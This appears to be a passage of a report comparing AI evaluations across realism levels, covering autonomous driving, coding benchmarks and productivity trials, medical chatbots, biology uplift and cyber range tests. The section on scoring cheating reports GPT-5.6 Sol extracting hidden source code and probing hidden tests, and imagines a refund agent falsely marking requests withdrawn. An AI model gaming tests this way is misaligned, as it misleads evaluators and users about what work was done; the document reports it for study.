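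The choice of unit also matters. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair benchmark. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.

Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day, and its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes the benchmark suitable for judging whether the cars improve on current traffic, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and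 90% lower than for drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern safety features.

With effects this large, the remaining differences between the groups would have to be enormous to explain the whole reduction. GRADE lets assessors raise the rating of a non-randomised study in cases like this. The evidence is much weaker for crash types where the gap is small. For example, Waymo had 19 crashes that followed an earlier collision and set off an airbag, against an expected 30, a difference it does not mark as statistically significant.

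The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. It uses the crash comparison only as a check afterwards.

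## Software and office work tested at several levels of realism

Researchers have tested AI on software development at almost every level of realism, from public benchmarks to the daily output of whole companies, and the results often conflict. In early 2025, leading models could solve about half of the problems in a well-known benchmark, yet experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they had access to AI.

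Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. To change the code, they usually submit a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the project. In open-source projects, whose code is public, people called maintainers decide which pull requests to merge.

### Benchmarks built from real code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from problem reports, or issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed the problem. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, most of which check the fix or check that nothing else broke. The code and the problems are real, but this is still a public benchmark, so it belongs at level 3 of the Unified AIRL.

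OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out.

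The flaws affected 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the flaws made models look worse than they were. Contamination, meaning that a model saw test material during training, made them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning referred to a setting that the hidden tests required but that appeared only in a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

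OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them, while a separate review by engineers counted 249 broken tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

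This casts doubt on the score of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Lenient tests could explain many of those passes, since the engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A score near 80% on either benchmark therefore doesn't estimate the share of real issues a model can fix.

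### Passing the tests and writing acceptable code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether code that passes human-written tests is good enough to use. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average to resolve. The model's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts, each on a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly.

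The 38% is close to what one would predict from METR's own test suite. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour. The success rate therefore changed little on real projects scored by automatic tests, but it fell to zero when the work had to be ready to merge.

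Both figures are rough. The 38% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points, and no successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. METR researchers, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed the code. The two projects also have unusually strict standards for documentation and testing, so other projects might accept the same code.

In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written what.

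The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their decisions were either inconsistent or stricter than the original ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

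The baseline is based on only 47 human fixes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap of about 15 points. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates are also rising more slowly than test scores is much weaker, because the difference is not statistically significant when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

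METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after reviewers comment. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections for poor style. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their standard easier to meet than usual.

METR and OpenAI used different methods to study whether automatic tests reject good code, which may explain why their results appear to disagree. METR had maintainers review whether failed fixes for 27 issues were correct, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, looking for tests that could reject a correct solution, and found flawed tests in more than half of them. A fix rejected by a flawed test may still be wrong, so the share of tasks with flawed tests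 can be higher than the share with wrongly rejected fixes.

### What counts as success when a model cheats

The choice of scoring rule can change a result greatly even when the tasks and test environment stay the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test suite as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

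METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The gap is so large partly because the cheating affected several of the longest tasks, which have the most influence on the estimate when the time horizon is long. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for some of those tasks, which is why the interval is very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

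For a competence claim, cheating should normally count as failure, because the user wants the work done within the rules. If the refund agent cleared its queue by marking difficult requests as withdrawn, the retailer would not consider them settled. But a safety evaluator measuring what a model can do can't assume it would have failed without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low for that purpose. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how each responds to the instructions.

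### Experiments with working programmers

Unfinished code from a model may still save its user time, but a test of the model alone can't show this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

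The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. This gap is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

The trial had a control group and took place in the operational environment, with programmers working on tasks they had chosen themselves. Its result contradicted several experiments in more artificial settings, which had found people working 21–56% faster on isolated tasks. The result also seemed hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores of the time.

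METR suggested that unusable code helps explain the contradiction, since programmers have to finish what the AI leaves undone. Its own estimates suggest this can't be the full explanation. The *Research Update* estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's attempts ready to merge, about half the 1.3 hours the original work took. If fixing the code were the only work left, using AI would have saved time. The estimates may be too low, or the developers may have lost time in other ways, such as writing instructions and reading code they later threw away.

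*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines workplace trials at three companies, which gave a random selection of their developers an earlier kind of AI tool that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of about 10 percentage points implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain the difference from METR's trial of experts. METR also measured the time spent on a given task, whereas the companies counted how many tasks people finished.

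METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. Among the original developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new ones, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

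By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them unaided. One avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR believes its estimates are probably too low and calls them very weak evidence of the size of the change.

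*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this selection could matter. The overall speed-up in METR's data was about 6%. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, raised the estimate to 20%. The higher figure illustrates the possible bias and is not meant as a best guess.

### Output in everyday use

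Researchers who use records of ordinary work don't have to persuade people to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

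The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because AI may not account for all of this rise, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Part of this increase is a jump when a developer starts using AI, but the larger part is associated with accumulated use. AI is less certain to have caused the larger part, because productive developers may simply use AI more.

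Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave smaller average increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people were not splitting their work into smaller pull requests, though a public target also gives them a reason to do so. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company had unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

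Meanwhile, the company's standard for accepting code changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also more often approved changes without comment. Developers did not reverse merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the reversal rate would miss many slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

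Open-source projects may have a similar weakness. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. Merging can therefore be a less demanding measure of success in everyday use, the more realistic setting, than in METR's experiment, where a maintainer examined every fix.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output further, from lines of code to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the previous year avoided comparisons with people who were privately using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the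 developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when a version is ready. Their model treats each stage as a combination of earlier output, which AI can increase, and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

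A simplified version of the calculation shows the consequence. Let *A* be the output of the earlier stage, *H* the human effort at the next one, and *Y* the result, all starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, the standard formula is:

> *Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of *A* would raise *Y* by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a company that wants more finished software has to speed up reviewing as well as writing.

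Demirer and colleagues also checked four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though by very different amounts across marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and they did not cover software that companies write for their own use.

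### Office work

Tests of office work also differ in how much of a job they include. In GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation, experts judge single pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. OpenAI notes that specialists write the tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination, and that trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. These practices avoid two of the main problems with SWE-bench. The Remote Labor Index instead uses whole freelance projects, which are closer to what a client pays for.

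A model could do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index without either result being wrong. If a project has ten parts and a model does each one acceptably 90% of the time, only about 35% of projects will be acceptable, assuming its mistakes are independent and the client needs every part to be right. METR's *Research Update* found a similar problem in software, where each defect might have been easy to fix but nearly every attempt had several. The Remote Labor Index is therefore more relevant to anyone buying complete projects, while GDPval is more relevant to an employee who asks for a draft and then edits it.

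Neither test shows how much more an office produces once its staff use AI. Evidence from the field includes a survey by METR (2026), whose respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff, who knew that people in its earlier trial had overestimated their gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group studied. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. The survey is useful evidence that people perceive a growing benefit, but a weak measure of office output.

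### Why the results differ

A more realistic study may give a lower figure because the earlier test overstated the model's ability, because the two studies measured different quantities, or because they tested different generations of models. The five comparisons below differ in how well they separate these explanations.

| Less realistic evidence | More realistic evidence | Relationship | Likeliest explanation |
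|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour | 38% of real issues averaging 1.3 hours, scored by tests | Confirmed | Similar tasks and the same kind of scoring |
| Fixes that pass SWE-bench tests | Maintainers' decisions on the same fixes | Same direction, roughly half as high | Lenient tests and a stricter standard |
| Experiments on isolated tasks: 21–56% faster | METR's 2025 trial: 19% slower | Reversed | Different tasks, people and tools |
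| METR's 2025 trial: 19% slower | He and colleagues: output 1.46 times as high | Reversed | Probably newer models and a different measure |
| Commits up 180% | Releases up 30% | Same direction, much smaller | Different quantities |

METR's review by maintainers is the best evidence that a test overstated ability, because the models and the code were the same and only the judges changed. Even here, part of the gap arises because the maintainers also judged quality, which the test didn't measure. If a working fix is rejected for its style, the test still measured correctness accurately. The test got correctness wrong only when a fix passed without solving the reported problem. METR recorded the reasons for rejection, so readers can tell these cases apart. Comparisons like this, in which only one feature differs, are also the most useful for calibrating a scale.

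Demirer and colleagues' figures for commits (180%) and releases (30%) probably differ because they measure different things. Both come from the same developers using the same tools, so the 180% is not a mistaken estimate of the 30%. Estimates of time saved also depend on what is measured. In an analysis of how long AI-assisted software work would have taken without AI, Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The time needed to reproduce everything they made is therefore an upper bound on the time that AI saved them.

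The third explanation, that models improved, could plausibly account for the change from a slowdown in early 2025 to higher output in 2026, but no study here isolates its effect. METR's follow-up lost too many participants and tasks to do so. He et al. tried to estimate the effect of three model releases, but a fictitious release date in August 2025 produced an effect as large as the real ones. Models had improved at the same time as AI use was growing rapidly across the company.

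Their data also suggest that the age of the code matters. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. METR's 2025 trial studied developers working on established projects, so its result may conflict less with the company's than it first appears to. To separate the effects of the model and the code's age, researchers could randomly assign an old model, a new one or no AI to the same kinds of task in both old and new repositories.

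## Medicine, biology and computer security tested at several levels of realism

Most of the software studies changed the models, the people and the tasks at the same time, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A medical experiment led by researchers at Oxford avoids much of this problem by keeping the models and the written cases the same and changing who questioned the models.

### Members of the public using chatbots

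Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written case. For each of the ten cases, three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, which for most of that last group meant an internet search.

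The researchers also gave the cases directly to the three models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The chatbots did very well at naming conditions by themselves, but people in the comparison group, who mostly searched the internet, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the chatbots. The two groups chose the right level of care about equally often.

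The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, which suggests that users had left out something the model needed. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, and a third of these were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often.

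The models were partly at fault. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. For every model and every case, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

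The simulated patients predicted real people's results little better. Their scores for choosing care were weakly related to those of real people, and their scores for naming conditions were not related at all. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong one. The retailer's refund agent got 96% of simulated requests right, but that score may also be a poor guide to its results with real customers, because a program played the customers in that test too.

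The participants in the Oxford study were not ill. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* notes that they followed a script and that the researchers used the models through a programming interface, without the instructions that shape consumer products such as ChatGPT. On the Unified AIRL, the study's written cases would keep it below level 5, which requires real data, even though more than a thousand people took part.

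The models also date from 2024, when the researchers collected the data. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will do better too. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with later models.

People with medical training may benefit more from a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible suggestion. But the two studies used different cases, so training is only one possible reason for the opposite results.

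### An exam that made models look worse

Exam-style tests can also understate how well a model would help a patient. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In their test, they told the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

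In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera suspected that these instructions had caused many of the errors. They wrote 17 cases and gave them to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With exam-style instructions, the models recommended the right level of care 63.6% of the time. When they received messages like those a patient might type and could answer in their own words, they did so 70.1% of the time.

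That difference is modest, but researchers found a huge one in a narrower experiment. They used an asthma emergency and changed only the form of the answer.

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

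Three of the models consistently recommended emergency care when they could write freely, but usually picked a less urgent option when the answers were multiple choice. A patient would have read the written advice, so the exam measured the wrong output in this case.

The experiment doesn't show how ChatGPT Health performs, because it was unavailable in Australia and Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. They also tried the original study's prompts on two emergencies, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 versions of each, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only seven versions of the asthma case and nine of the diabetes complication. Removing the exam instructions improved some models' results and worsened others'. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the free-text answers, including their own. They agreed 94.7% of the time, but no doctor checked the ratings.

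This result is compatible with the Oxford study. Researchers wrote the patient-style messages, and no conversation followed any of them. Requiring the answer as a letter can lower a score and a well-prepared description can raise it, so a test with both features could give a score that is too high or too low.

### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but still makes every decision.

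*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The tool ran on GPT-4o. Independent doctors reviewed records of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8% in that group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

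A larger group of institutions then ran a trial in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The model was again GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

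Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

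The trial did not rule out a benefit either. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. But only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, so 13 fewer would be a substantial improvement. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions.

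Clinicians with the tool kept better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Both Penda studies found an improvement in documented care but no clear improvement in patients' health. The studies took place in the same clinics with nearly the same tool.

One possible reason is that most patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement. Another is that reviewers judged the visits from written notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. The choice of reviewer also matters. In the earlier study, the doctors' ratings showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 22% reduction.

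Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts in the trial and rated 92% of the tool's responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Testing the model alone would have produced a high score without showing how clinicians responded to its advice.

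Such averages can hide rare successes. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who said that, without the tool, she would have sent an infant home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can help, but a trial of this size cannot measure how often it does.

### Clinics in the United States and China

Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, had matched or beaten primary care doctors in simulated consultations with trained actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. This version, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked patients about their symptoms by text up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

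AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

These results roughly agree with the simulations, but they come from a narrower and safer version of the job. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate of stopped conversations could still be up to about 3%.

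The study also had no group of patients without AMIE. The doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working unaided. The final diagnosis came from the patient's medical record eight weeks later, and the list may have influenced what the doctors wrote there. The patients' high satisfaction is also hard to attribute to AMIE alone, because the supervising doctor corrected any errors with them before they filled in the questionnaire.

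In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, to do so with help from staff, or to go straight to the appointment. The paper lists the model as "GPT-4.0 mini", probably meaning GPT-4o mini. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

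Appointments took 3.14 minutes on average after patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. The reduction is about 24% if the time specialists spent reading reports is included. Patients spent another 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. Help from staff made no measurable difference.

Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping them coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the comparison group's reports. But the comparison reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. The trial supports the claim that the chatbot saves specialists time in these hospitals, but it provides no evidence about whether patients became healthier.

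Members of the public managed a short conversation with PreA without help. PreA asked the questions and passed the answers to a specialist, while the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention and what to believe. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

None of these clinical studies used a model released in 2026. For the newest models, the medical evidence here consists of written cases like those of Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

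### Biology

Written biology tests consist of expert-level questions in technical language. The best known include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which cover factual knowledge and short computer tasks. Leading models outperform experts on these kinds of tests, which has raised fears that the models could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that fear directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, belongs in SecureBio's third tier, above all computer tests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet without language models.

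The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once these came out. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models reducing the chance of success to about a quarter and with models more than doubling it.

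The researchers had expected far more people to finish, planning for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A separate survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

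After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model also gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

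The results for partial progress were similar. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without them. In growing cells, the task with the most successes, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker because it leaves out some of the randomised participants.

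The trial does not establish whether models can help beginners finish the work. Its firmest finding is that a very large effect of these models on beginners is unlikely. A prediction from the written tests that beginners using mid-2025 models would perform like experts would have been wrong.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The written tests may overstate how useful a model is to someone who can't recognise a wrong answer. In one task the models often gave incorrect technical details, which beginners would have struggled to notice. The trial may also understate what people could do with more practice. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, which is some evidence against this second explanation. Both groups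 named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because practical skills are easier to learn by watching.

The setting was easier than a real project in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial included only beginners, so it can't establish how much models help trained scientists. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

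### Computer security

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a purpose-built computer system and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag. The flag makes scoring easy, but each challenge tests only a few skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges in April 2026. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

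The institute also built a simulated company network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A model's score on separate challenges is a poor guide to whether it can complete a chain this long. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten. But an expert challenge may be harder than most steps on the network, and an attacker can often retry a step, so nobody could have predicted the three in ten from the 73%.

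In later tests by the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are wide, about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the newer one, so chance could account for the difference. The newer version also finished a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten attempts.

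The simulated networks lack the defenders and software that usually protect real ones, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but the institute cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

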